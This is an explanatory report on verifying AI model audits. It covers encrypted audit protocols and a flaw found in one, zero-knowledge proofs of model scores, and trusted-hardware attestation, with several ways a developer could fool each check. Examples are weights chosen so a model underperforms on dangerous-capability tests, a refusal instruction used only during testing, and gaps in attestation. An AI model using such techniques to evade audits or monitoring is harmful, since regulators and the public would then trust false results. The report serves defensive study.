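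The developer could open the envelope to a different answer only if it had two seeds whose bits agree in every position the auditor can see but differ in at least $\varepsilon q$ of the others. Any given pair of seeds meets this condition with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon/2)^q$ over the auditor's random choice, and the scheme makes $q$ large enough to keep that below $2^{-3K}$. There are at most $2^{2K}$ pairs, so the chance that at least one works is at most $2^{-K}$.

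In step 3, Cai and colleagues describe the auditor as revealing the key itself, but their pseudocode uses only the encrypted key, $\mathrm{Enc}(k)$, which could expose the developer's secret design. A dishonest auditor could copy some encrypted bits from a table and present them as its encrypted key. The developer's recomputation would still match, and the auditor would receive a value it knows, encrypted under a piece of the secret design. It could then guess the piece by encrypting the known value under each guess and looking for a match. To prevent this, the auditor should have to reveal $k$ and the random numbers it used to encrypt it, so that the developer can reproduce $\mathrm{Enc}(k)$ exactly. Anyone replaying the audit needs $k$ anyway to decrypt $d$.

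### Can the developer still lie?

In a theorem about this version of the scheme, Cai and colleagues claim that if VS.Eval, the replay program, accepts the public record, the developer almost certainly gave the answers that VS.Encode and VS.Checker would have given. The theorem is false for some of the ciphers their definitions allow, and the counterexample is short enough to check by hand.

First, the auditor must use a new key for every request. Cai and colleagues have the auditor choose a key before the protocol starts and do not tell it to choose another. But the auditor reveals the key in step 3, so from the second request onwards the developer could encrypt any lie it wanted. In the faulty product example, the developer lies at table 6, after the auditor has checked the inputs and several other tables. Cai's proof relies on the developer learning the key only after it has produced $d$,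 which is true only of the first request if the auditor uses a single key.

Using a new key each time is still not enough. Cai and colleagues require the auditor's cipher to hide messages, meaning that no efficient program can tell which of two messages the auditor encrypted, but they don't require it to resist alteration. The cipher that adds a secret string hides messages if the string is random and used only once, but anyone who knows the message can turn its encryption into that of another message without knowing the string.

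Take the same numbers as before. The true result is 0101, the secret string is 0011, and the developer finds 0110 under the outer layer. Its encoder has claimed that the result is 1101. The developer knows the true result, because it can decrypt $\mathrm{Enc}(c)$, and it sees that the truth and the lie differ only in the first bit. It flips the first bit of 0110 and seals 1110. The auditor reveals its key, the developer finds the request legitimate, and the envelope opens correctly. The auditor then adds 0011 to 1110, gets 1101, and concludes that the encoder told the truth. In general, the developer seals

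$$d' = d \oplus c \oplus c'$$

where $\oplus$ is the bit-by-bit addition. This works every time, and it works just as well for a false input or a false $\bot$.

The definition also requires messages to be longer than the key, so the secret string cannot itself be the key. The auditor would instead stretch a short key into a long string that looks random, which does not affect the developer's trick. The cipher then meets the definition, because a program that could tell two encrypted messages apart could also tell the stretched string from a random one.

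The proof goes wrong where Cai argues that a developer without the key has a negligible chance of producing a valid encryption of its lie. Cai cites only the definition of a private-key cipher, which does not guarantee this. The later proof by Cai and colleagues takes the same step without giving a reason. Hiding the message does little here, since the developer holds the key to the outer layer and already knows the message. The auditor needs a guarantee that nobody can alter it. In *Useable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Viand raises a related doubt about the whole field, questioning whether definitions that cover only the secrecy of data and assume the server follows the rules are enough for real deployments.

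Cai and colleagues suggest using DES, a 1977 American standard that encrypts 64-bit blocks, which does better than the counterexample. Changing one bit of an encrypted block scrambles the whole block when the auditor decrypts it, so the developer can't steer the result towards its lie. But DES keys have only 56 bits. The developer knows both $c$ and $E_k(c)$, so before sealing anything it could try every key until it found the one that turns $c$ into $E_k(c)$. In 1998, a purpose-built machine found a DES key by brute force in under three days. A modern cipher with a 128-bit key would prevent this search, but the auditor would still have to choose carefully how to encrypt answers longer than one block. One popular method, counter mode, uses the cipher to generate a secret string and adds it to the message, which brings back the original problem.

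### Replacing the cipher with a tag

A one-time authentication tag would repair the gap. The auditor picks a prime number $q$ larger than any possible answer and two secret numbers $a$ and $b$, each at random from 0 to $q-1$. Instead of encrypting the result a second time, it computes a tag on the encrypted result:

$$t = ac + b \bmod q$$

The rest of the protocol stays the same. The developer decrypts the tag and seals it in an envelope. The auditor then reveals $a$ and $b$, and the developer checks the request and opens the envelope. The auditor accepts the encoder's answer $c'$ only if the tag equals $ac' + b \bmod q$.

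To get a lie accepted, the developer would have to seal $t + a(c'-c) \bmod q$, which requires knowing $a$. The tag reveals nothing about $a$, because for every possible $a$, exactly one $b$ would have produced the same tag. All $q$ values of $a$ therefore remain equally likely, and each requires a different false tag, so the developer's chance of guessing right is $1/q$.

In the running example, 0101 is the number 5 and the lie 1101 is 13. With $q = 17$, $a = 3$ and $b = 10$, the true tag is 25 mod 17, or 8. The correct tag for the lie is 49 mod 17, or 15. A developer that knows only 5, 13 and 8 has one chance in 17 of guessing 15. If $q$ is a prime of about 128 bits, the chance of guessing the tag is practically zero.

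The auditor needs new values of $a$ and $b$ for every request, for the same reason it needed new keys. If a developer lies in one of $N$ requests, the chance that the lie goes undetected is $1/q$, however large $N$ is.

The new version of VS.Eval also needs a correction. As Cai and colleagues print it, the program checks the answers one by one but returns "accept" as soon as one passes, so it would miss a lie at table 6 if it started with an honest answer about an input. The surrounding text makes clear that the program should check every answer, so this looks like a slip in the pseudocode, not a flaw in the idea.

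### Random challenges in electronic voting

Voters who use electronic machines that encrypt their votes have a similar problem, because they can't tell from the encrypted ballot whether it contains the candidate they chose. In the mid-2000s, the cryptographer Josh Benaloh proposed that the machine print the encrypted ballot, or a hash of it, before the voter decides whether to cast the ballot or challenge it. If the voter challenges it, the machine reveals the random numbers it used, and anyone can encrypt the same vote with those numbers and check whether the result matches the printout. The voter then discards the challenged ballot and starts again, because the random numbers would let them prove to a vote buyer how they had voted.

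The voter never checks the ballot they actually cast. The machine is deterred only because it can't predict which ballots voters will challenge. If it alters a share $f$ of the ballots and voters challenge $k$ of them at random, the chance of catching it at least once is

$$1 - (1-f)^k$$

If the machine alters 1% of ballots, 100 challenges catch it with probability 63%, and 300 with probability 95%.

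An auditor could save work by checking the encoder's answers at random in the same way, as long as the encoder gave them all before learning which ones the auditor would check. But random checks suit elections better than audits, because changing a few votes rarely changes who wins, while a single false answer can turn a failed audit into a pass. One test of the eight-table program involves fourteen answers, and the malicious encoder needs to falsify only one of them. If the auditor runs 1,000 such tests and only one hits the fault, one of the 14,000 answers is false, and 300 random checks would find it about 2% of the time. Random checks work best against products that fail often, because the developer must then falsify more answers. Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by checking every answer, and their auditor, unlike the voter, can still use an answer after checking it.

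However, Benaloh's way of opening a ballot would simplify the check on inputs. The developer could reveal the random numbers it used to encrypt 46, and the auditor could repeat the encryption with the public key. This gives nothing away, because the auditor chose the 46. The method would replace six of the fourteen checks in the example and wouldn't need VS.Checker. It doesn't work for results, because they come from a long computation on encrypted data and so the developer has no single set of random numbers to reveal. The developer could show that it decrypted a result correctly by handing over its decryption key, but that would expose the design.

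Most audits of AI models can't use VS.Checker in any form. The auditor can question the developer about an encrypted result only because the auditor computed that result. When the developer runs the model on its own machines and sends back text, the auditor has nothing to re-encrypt. Random challenges are more adaptable. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, proposes recording what passes over a data centre's network, having the operator commit to the records, and then checking a random sample, for instance by running parts of the computation again on separate hardware. Unlike VS.Checker, which depends only on mathematics and the public record, this plan needs recording equipment that captures the traffic accurately.

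### Costs and open problems

Homomorphic encryption is slow, and VS.Checker adds to the work. Testing the eight-table program on a single input takes 44 homomorphic computations. The auditor runs the eight tables, the encoder reruns them, and then the auditor and the developer each run the auditor's cipher fourteen times. Everyone who replays the audit must repeat much of this work. Each table also runs inside a universal circuit, which is larger than the circuit it simulates.

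LIMSWiki's *Homomorphic encryption* reports that the first implementation of fully homomorphic encryption took about 30 minutes for each basic operation on a bit. At that speed, running a table with 1,000 such operations once would have taken about three weeks. Later versions are many orders of magnitude faster, but Cai and colleagues still described the technique as far from efficient and presented their scheme only as a first step showing that such an audit is possible.

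Cai and colleagues suggested garbled circuits as a faster replacement. A garbled circuit is an encrypted circuit that someone can run without understanding it, but normally on only one input, since a second run could reveal its contents. They cite a comparison by Huang and colleagues, which found garbled circuits much faster than a homomorphic scheme at counting the places where two strings differ. Cai also warned that a simple version would show the auditor the values passed between tables.

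Zhong took up the suggestion in 2016 and designed an extra step that translates a value from one garbled circuit's keys to the next without exposing it. To catch a cheating developer, Zhong uses cut-and-choose, which resembles Benaloh's challenge. The developer garbles every circuit several times, and the auditor checks whether some of the copies were prepared properly. If the auditor checked nine of ten copies and ran the tenth, a single corrupted copy would go undetected with probability 1/10. A colleague, Ji, has implemented Zhong's scheme in Java. Zhong concedes that the homomorphic version is better at detecting cheating, because the auditor can work backwards from an answer to check it.

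Some other open problems concern what the developer has to make public. Cai would like to hide the shape of the graph, perhaps inside a larger graph, and points to methods for disguising people's identities in social networks. But hiding it too well would turn the audit back into a black-box test. Other ways of choosing tests may need different information about the design. Cai and colleagues leave open what that information would be and how a developer could safely provide it.

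Even with the tag and fresh keys, VS.Checker verifies only the developer's answers about the encrypted design. The developer could still sell a different design, or pick a harmless input when the auditor asks to test a particular path.

Cai and colleagues also hoped to spare everyone the repeated computation by using *verifiable computing*, in which whoever runs a program supplies a short proof that the result is correct. Checking the proof takes much less work than rerunning the program. But they judged that this did not yet fit their problem, because the methods they knew of could not hide the design from the person checking the proof.

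## Can cryptographic proofs replace trust in the developer's code?

Cryptographers can now produce the kind of proof that Cai and colleagues lacked, even for large AI models. The developer can run any program, but it must send a proof with its answer, and the auditor checks that proof on its own machine with a small public program. The auditor therefore doesn't need to work out which program the developer ran, because a malicious encoder can succeed only if it can also prove false statements.

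Mathematicians already work this way with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program at Lean's core tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof, or whether the author was honest. But Lean checks only the statement that somebody typed in, which may not be the one they meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, so 3 − 5 comes out as 0, and Lean will accept a proof that 3 − 5 + 5 = 5. A person still has to read the statement and confirm that it is the intended one. Similarly, the checking program in an audit can confirm that a score follows from certain equations, but the auditor has to make sure that the equations describe the right test.

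### Proving a score

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a result follows from a computation on secret inputs without revealing anything else about those inputs. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use such proofs to audit a language model whose architecture (the arrangement of its layers) is public and whose weights are secret.

1. The auditor decides how to score the model and which scores count as a pass. The developer turns the architecture and the scoring rule into a fixed list of equations.
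2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor picks the test questions and sends them.
4. The developer runs the model and sends the score, with a proof that the committed weights give this score on these questions.
5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the score is a pass.

The developer commits to the weights before it sees the auditor's questions, so it can't adjust the weights to suit them. But it does see the questions eventually, so the auditor needs new ones for every audit and can't use any that are too dangerous to share.

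To see what the equations look like, take a tiny model with two secret weights, $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -2$. It multiplies them by the two numbers in a question, adds the results and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. For the question (4, 5), the developer has to find values that satisfy

$$p = 4w_1, \qquad q = 5w_2, \qquad s = p + q, \qquad (s, a) \in T$$

where $T$ is a public table that gives the right answer $a$ for every possible total $s$. The committed weights force $p$ to be 12, $q$ to be −10 and $s$ to be 2, so $a$ has to be "yes". A developer that would prefer "no" has no solution to prove. The auditor sees the question and the answer, but not the weights or the total.

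*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a survey by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), explains that proofs for large models need the same two techniques: equations for additions and multiplications, and lookup tables for functions that are awkward to write as arithmetic. The equations work with whole numbers, so the developer usually has to round the model's weights first, and the proof then applies to the rounded copy.

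The statement the developer has to prove includes both the questions and the score, so the developer can't encode a different input, invent the run or misreport the result. Those were three of its five ways to hide the boiler's fault.

### How a short check can cover a long computation

Checking every equation directly would take about as long as running the model, and it would reveal the weights. Most proof systems for large language models instead use *sumcheck*, a method from the early 1990s for checking a long sum in a few steps. It suits AI models because they spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and every entry in the result is a sum of products.

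Suppose the developer has committed to the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. It places them at the corners of a square, using a formula that also has a value everywhere else:

$$f(x, y) = 2 + 3x + y + xy$$

Here $f(0,0) = 2$, $f(0,1) = 3$, $f(1,0) = 5$ and $f(1,1) = 7$. The developer adds $f(x,0)$ and $f(x,1)$ and sends the auditor the result, $5 + 7x$. The auditor tries $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, gets 5 and 12, and confirms that they add up to 17. It then picks a random value for $x$, say 4, for which the developer's formula gives 33.

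The developer must now show that $f(4,0) + f(4,1) = 33$. It sends $14 + 5y$, and the auditor confirms that the values at $y = 0$ and $y = 1$, which are 14 and 19, add up to 33. The auditor picks a random $y$, say 3, which gives 29. Finally, the developer opens its commitment at the single point (4, 3), and the auditor confirms that $f$ is 29 there.

A developer that claimed 18 would have to send a false formula at the start, such as $5 + 8x$. The true and false formulas are different straight lines, so they agree for at most one value of $x$. When the auditor picks 4, the false formula gives 37 instead of 33, and the developer has to justify this new false value. Unless one of the auditor's picks happens to be a point where the true and false formulas agree, the developer will eventually have to open the commitment to a value it doesn't contain.

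Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime $p$. A sum of $2^n$ terms takes $n$ rounds, and if the developer's formulas have degree at most $d$, a lie survives with probability at most

$$\frac{nd}{p}$$

For a billion products, $n$ is about 30 and $d$ is 2, so with a prime of about 255 bits the chance is negligible. The developer still has to work through all billion terms, which is why producing a proof takes much longer than checking it. A zero-knowledge version also has to disguise the messages, because $5 + 7x$ reveals that the first two numbers add up to 5.

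The developer can produce the proof without the auditor being online by using the *Fiat–Shamir transform*, which replaces the auditor's random choices with hashes of the messages so far. The exchange becomes a file that anyone can check later.

### From toy models to 400 billion parameters

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) built a system that could prove evaluations of many kinds of model. Each proof includes a hash of the weights, so a reader can confirm that the same model gave all the answers. The developer can publish a bundle of these proofs, or add a further proof that reveals only the final score. But the system was slow. The largest language model they tried had 250,000 weights and needed a separate proof for each *token* (a word or part of a word), and one proof took 46 minutes.

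In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) went further by having the developer commit to its training data as well as its weights, and prove that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then ask about either, for instance whether the data include a particular copyrighted work, and get an answer with a proof. The cost was as low as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. The proof shows only that the developer trained on the committed data, so it can't reveal whether someone tampered with the data beforehand.

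Proving training is harder than proving an evaluation, because every training step adds to the work. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per step for an image model with 10 million parameters. They leave training out and prove only how the finished model performs.

The table below shows how quickly proofs of a model's answers have improved. The figures for zkLLM, a system from 2024, come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and those for DeepProve come from the survey by Xia and colleagues. The consultancy noze examined the results of Attestable, a start-up, in *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

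| System | Model and parameters | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 | 2,781 s per token | 0.7 MB | 2.7 s |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 s per run | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s |
| DeepProve, 2026 | Gemma 3, 270 million | 0.7 s per token | 13–18 MB | 1–3.7 s |
| Liang and colleagues, 2026 | Four models, 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s per 512 tokens | about 20 MB | 0.4 s |
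| Attestable, 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.02 s per token | 5–8 MB | 0.2–0.6 s |

The hardware and security settings differ, so the table is a poor guide to which method is best. Liang and colleagues also estimated the audit time by timing the main operations separately on made-up data and adding up the results, rather than timing a complete audit. The same method gives 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, so the time grows much more slowly than the model. Committing to the weights takes longer, at roughly two minutes per billion parameters, but the developer has to do this only once per model.

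Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November and reports proofs for the largest model so far. According to Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026), the system proves 110 tokens per second on a single Nvidia H100 chip for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of those parameters for any one token, which probably helps.

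At that speed, FlashProve would make it practical to prove many evaluations. If a test has 1,000 questions and the model writes 2,000 tokens per question, one chip could prove all two million tokens in about five hours. The 2024 system of South and colleagues would have needed 176 years, even for a model more than a million times smaller. If the model reasons at length and writes 50,000 tokens per question, FlashProve would need about five days on one chip, or a few hours if the developer split the questions among 40 chips.

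Llama 4 Maverick dates from April 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. Their developers keep their sizes secret, so outsiders can't say exactly how much longer a proof would take. Tests that involve other software are also difficult to prove. South and colleagues point out that a proof of a programming score would have to cover running the code the model writes, as well as writing it. If the model searches the web or uses another company's program, the proof has to accept those results without verifying them.

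*Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that recent studies of AI governance considered zero-knowledge proofs promising but impractical for the largest models. That now looks too pessimistic for evaluations, but practical proofs of training are still much further off. Xia and colleagues list a system that takes two to four minutes to prove one step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. This is about a thousand times as long as the step itself takes.

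### What the auditor still has to trust

The equations may allow answers that the intended program would never give. Division is an easy place to make this mistake, because these systems can't divide directly. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues express the whole-number result $b$ of dividing $a$ by $c$ as

$$a = bc + r, \qquad 0 \le r < c$$

For 17 divided by 5, $b$ must be 3 and $r$ must be 2. If a programmer leaves out the condition on $r$, the developer can choose $b = 1$ and $r = 12$, or almost any other pair, and the proof will still be valid. Cryptographers call such equations *under-constrained*. Ordinary testing can easily miss the missing condition, because an honest developer's software still computes 3.

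Xia and colleagues found something similar in a public version of zkLLM's code. The code didn't tie the weights' values to the claim, so the proof still passed after they changed the weights. A developer could have used this gap to swap one model for another. An auditor could guard against such gaps by using Lean to prove that the equations allow exactly the outputs the intended program would give. Someone would still have to confirm that the Lean description of the program was right.

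The checking program might also accept a proof of something false. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) shows that this can happen with a popular sumcheck-based system when it uses the Fiat–Shamir transform and the developer chooses the program. Whatever hash function the system uses, the developer can construct a program for which it accepts a false result. The developer can also take any program and any output, and write a new program that behaves identically but has an acceptable proof of that output. An auditor who tested the new program would find nothing wrong.

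Cryptographers usually justify the Fiat–Shamir transform by modelling the hash function as perfectly random. *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025), on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, warns that such idealised models can make people confident in schemes that are completely insecure in practice. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, on Bruce Schneier's security blog, describes the new cryptanalysis as exciting in theory but still highly contrived, and says it is unlikely to lead to real attacks.

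Schneier's assessment seems right for most uses of these proofs. An audit is less reassuring because the person who writes the program may well have a motive to cheat. In Liang and colleagues' procedure, for example, the developer produces the equations. The auditor can avoid this problem by generating the equations itself from the public architecture. It can also stay online and make the random choices, but then only people who trust that it chose at random have reason to believe the record.

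Some proof systems, including the one South and colleagues use, need public parameters made from a secret random number. Anyone who knew the number could forge proofs. To prevent this, many people each contribute a secret, and the parameters are safe as long as at least one contributor destroys theirs. More than 75 people or organisations had contributed to the parameters that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues describe. Other systems avoid this step, and an auditor who doubts it can require one of them.

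An auditor also needs to be able to inspect the proof system. When noze looked at Attestable's results in August 2026, Attestable hadn't named its proof system or published an analysis of its security, and outsiders had no way to repeat its tests. Until a company publishes such details, an auditor who runs its checking program is again relying on the developer's code.

Finally, the developer may commit to the wrong weights. Xia and colleagues describe an attack by Gong, Liu and Li in which a developer keeps a large model's architecture but chooses weights that make it behave like a much smaller model. The proof is still valid because those weights did produce the answers. A developer could use such weights to get a low score on a test for dangerous abilities. The proof is therefore of little use until the auditor has confirmed that the committed weights are those of the model people use.

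### Cheaper evidence

An auditor may accept weaker evidence that takes less work to produce and check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes that the developer commit to every intermediate value in a run, then reveal only the values and weights along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking about 12, whereas zkLLM took more than six minutes to produce a proof. But the auditor sees some of the weights, and checking a single path can miss a false value elsewhere.

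*Proof-of-learning*, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, provides evidence about how a model was trained. The developer saves copies of the model during training, and the auditor repeats a few stretches to check whether the results are close to the next saved copies. The auditor can't require an exact match because different chips round numbers slightly differently. Xia and colleagues class the result as statistical evidence, which lacks the guarantee of a cryptographic proof. Later researchers spoofed the method by creating records that passed the check without the training they were supposed to document.

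*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) compares several of these options. It recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which the auditor wants to rely only on cryptography and keep evidence that others can recheck. For a constant stream of results, it favours checking a sample. Trusted hardware, which Schnabl and colleagues use, is usually much faster than a full proof, but the auditor must trust the chip's manufacturer.

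## Can trusted hardware show which code ran?

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, which shields a program from the machine's owner. The processor can also sign a statement, called a *remote attestation*, of which software it loaded into that environment. A developer could then run the encoder on its own machine, and the auditor could check that it was the agreed encoder without needing a proof of every answer.

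### How a chip reports what it loaded

A developer could run VS.Encode, the encoder from Cai and colleagues' scheme, in a trusted execution environment (TEE). *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains how several hardware features work together to help show which code ran.

1. The processor sets aside memory for the encoder and keeps all other software out of it. This includes the operating system and the *hypervisor*, the program that divides one computer into several virtual machines.
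2. Most of a computer's memory is on separate chips, so the processor encrypts whatever it sends there, using a key that no software can read. The owner can still see which parts of memory the encoder uses, but not what they contain.
3. During start-up, each piece of software hashes the next one before starting it. The processor combines the hashes into a single value, the *measurement*, which software can add to but can't reset.
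4. The chip has a secret key that its maker built in, and the maker's certificate vouches for it.
5. The auditor sends a fresh random number. The processor signs a report that contains this number and the measurement, and the auditor checks both, along with the signature and the certificate.

If $m$ is the measurement so far and $s$ is the next piece of software, the processor replaces $m$ with

$$m' = H(m \,\|\, H(s))$$

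where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two strings.

A toy version shows why the developer can't hide a swap. Suppose the start-up software, the operating system and VS.Encode have the fingerprints 12, 40 and 7. To add a fingerprint, the processor multiplies the measurement so far by 3, adds the fingerprint and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. Starting from 0, it gets 12, then 76, then 33, so the auditor expects 33. If the developer loads the malicious encoder VS.Encode′, with fingerprint 8, the measurement is 34. If the developer also alters the operating system so that it always reports the encoder's fingerprint as 7, the measurement is 36, because the start-up software has already recorded the altered operating system's fingerprint, 41.

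The chain starts with code in the processor's read-only memory, which the owner can't change. With numbers this small, the developer could quickly find another program that gives 33, but nobody can do that with a real hash function.

Without the random number, the developer could run VS.Encode once, save the signed report and show it again after switching to VS.Encode′. The developer could also run VS.Encode just to get a signed report, while VS.Encode′ answers the auditor from another machine. To prevent this, the protected program creates a new pair of keys when it starts and puts the public key in the signed report. The auditor uses that key to set up an encrypted connection that only the protected program can read or answer.

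If the auditor trusts the hardware, it no longer needs VS.Checker and hardly needs homomorphic encryption. The developer can load the whole product into the trusted execution environment, where the tests can run on the unencrypted product.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues designed Attestable Audits, a system with three protocols, to test language models in this way. The developer supplies the model, and the auditor supplies the test program and the questions, which it has agreed with a regulator beforehand. Each side encrypts its files so that only the trusted execution environment can read them. This keeps the questions from the developer and the weights from the auditor.

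The preparation protocol is for models too large to test directly. The developer loads the full model into a trusted execution environment, which *quantizes* it by storing each weight with fewer bits. The environment hashes both versions, publishes an attestation that the quantized version came from the original, and returns the quantized version to the developer in encrypted form.

The audit protocol starts a new environment and publishes its attestation, which the developer and the auditor check before sending anything. The test program then runs the model in a *sandbox*, an inner enclosure that stops either from interfering with the rest of the system. The program outputs only one overall score, which limits how much of the weights a dishonest auditor could extract. The environment publishes the score in a public log, with an attestation linking the score to the hashes of the model, the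 test program and the questions, and then shuts down.

The inference protocol is for the model's users. An environment fetches the earlier attestations from the log, loads the developer's model and stops if the hash doesn't match. Each answer then comes with an attestation that links it to the user's question, the model and the score. A user who received a harmful answer could give that attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

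The printed pseudocode for the audit protocol signs the hashes of the model and the tests but not the score, which it publishes separately, so whoever carries the messages to the log could change the score without invalidating the signature. According to the accompanying text, the attestation covers the score, so the omission is probably a slip, but a programmer who copied the listing would reproduce it. The listings also leave out protection against replaying old messages, which Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge a real system would need.

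They also exclude attackers who block messages. A developer that controls the network connection could see a bad score on its way to the log and block it. To counter this, the auditor can treat a missing score as a failure.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the design on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits per weight. They ran it in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's trusted execution environment, on three tests of 500 prompts each: multiple-choice questions, news summaries, and user messages that included attempts to provoke toxic answers. For comparison, they ran the same quantized model on ordinary processors and a 16-bit version on a GPU, the type of chip that usually runs AI models.

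| | Enclave | Ordinary CPU, same number of cores | Ordinary CPU, same hourly price | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower than the ordinary CPU, so most of the delay came from running a language model without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that figure appears to be for an ordinary CPU, which cost $2.61 compared with $0.12 for the GPU. The enclave needs a larger machine and cost $5.80, about 48 times as much as the GPU.

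The GPU version also answered more questions correctly, partly because it hadn't lost precision. An audit of the quantized model might therefore miss a dangerous ability that the full model has. The preparation protocol proves that the quantized model came from the full one, but not that they behave alike.

At 1.84 tokens per second, the prototype would take more than 12 days to run an evaluation of two million tokens, at a cost of about $116. Anthropic's FlashProve can produce cryptographic proofs for the same number of tokens in about five hours, even with a model 50 times the size. By late 2026, proofs were therefore faster than this prototype, and trusted hardware is now faster than proofs only if it includes GPUs.

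### Protected GPUs

When Schnabl and colleagues wrote, a trusted execution environment could include only one Nvidia H100 GPU at a time. They expected a version using such GPUs might cost as little as five times the normal price. Nvidia has since added a mode that lets one protected virtual machine use all eight GPUs of an H100 or H200 server. This mode leaves the links between the GPUs unencrypted, so someone with access to the wiring might be able to read the data they carry.

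Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits to encrypt these links. An Nvidia employee, or at least someone with inside knowledge, promised eight-GPU support for the B200 in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, and a user later confirmed that it worked. The attestation covers both the CPU and the GPUs, and the developer can hold back the key to its weights until it has checked both. This check normally happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't slow down individual answers.

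NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports how much the protection slows Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters. Output fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the workload. The page advertises 98% of normal performance, but its own 14 measurements average closer to 96%. At that average, an evaluation that takes five hours without protection would take only about 12 minutes longer.

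Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack, according to VentureBeat. Nvidia presented it in January 2026, and CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reports that sales are planned to start in the second half of the year. The main weaknesses of Attestable Audits were speed and model size, which now look like much smaller problems than the security of the hardware.

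The attestation still doesn't cover what happens outside the environment, such as when the model searches the web during a test or the test program sends answers to another company's model for grading.

### What the measurement leaves out

A matching measurement shows that the machine loaded the agreed software, but other things can change how that software behaves. WhatsApp's Private Processing is an example. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, wanted to offer AI summaries of private messages without being able to read them, so it runs the AI model in trusted execution environments with AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs. The security company Trail of Bits examined the system before launch and describes the main problems in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

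The system read some of its settings after the processor had taken the measurement. One setting could make it load additional code, so a Meta employee could have added a program that copied every message while users' phones still received the expected measurement. A developer could use the same gap to run a malicious encoder with a valid attestation. Meta fixed the gap by restricting what the settings can contain and rejecting dangerous ones.

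The measurement also left out the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system. A malicious hypervisor could have added a fake device to these tables and used it to read protected memory. Meta's new start-up program checks the tables, so any change to them now shows up in the measurement.

There were also mistakes in how the phones checked the report. They relied on the firmware to report which security updates it had, although firmware with a known flaw could misreport this. The report also contained no fresh random number, so an attacker who broke into one environment could have saved its report and keys and used them indefinitely on a fake server anywhere. heise's *Writing Help* adds that the phones at first accepted any AMD processor of the right type, whether or not it belonged to Meta, and that the system did not check the security of its Nvidia GPUs.

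Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports that the review took 12 weeks and found 28 issues, eight of them serious. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits still concluded that trusted execution environments can support private AI services if engineers get hundreds of details right.

Meta had good reason to want these gaps found, and it hired the people who found them. An audited developer might leave a gap open on purpose, so the auditor has to review the whole system and can't let the developer decide what goes into the measurement.

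Some gaps are specific to AI models. If the measurement covers the weights but not the instructions that the system adds to every question, the developer could add an instruction to refuse anything about weapons, run the test and remove the instruction afterwards. Gloria Z also warns about careless ways of hashing a model. For instance, a hash of the weights as one long list doesn't record how they fit together, so two models with the same list but different structures would share a hash.

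Even a complete measurement covers only the system's state at start-up. An attacker who later takes control of the operating system's core can change programs without changing the measurement. Designers of such systems therefore leave out everything the system doesn't need, such as tools for logging in remotely or installing software.

The auditor may also end up connected to the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker can let the auditor verify a genuine machine and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this attack. The flaw also affects WhatsApp's system, because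 the attestation identifies the software but not the server's location.

### The maker's key

The auditor believes a report because the chip's maker has certified the key that signed it. Gloria Z points out that anyone who obtains such a key, or can persuade the maker to certify a new one, can sign a report with any measurement and doesn't need the chip. Intel, AMD, Nvidia or Amazon could therefore help a developer pass any audit, willingly or under pressure from a government. The auditor has no practical way to check the chip, because its design and manufacture are secret.

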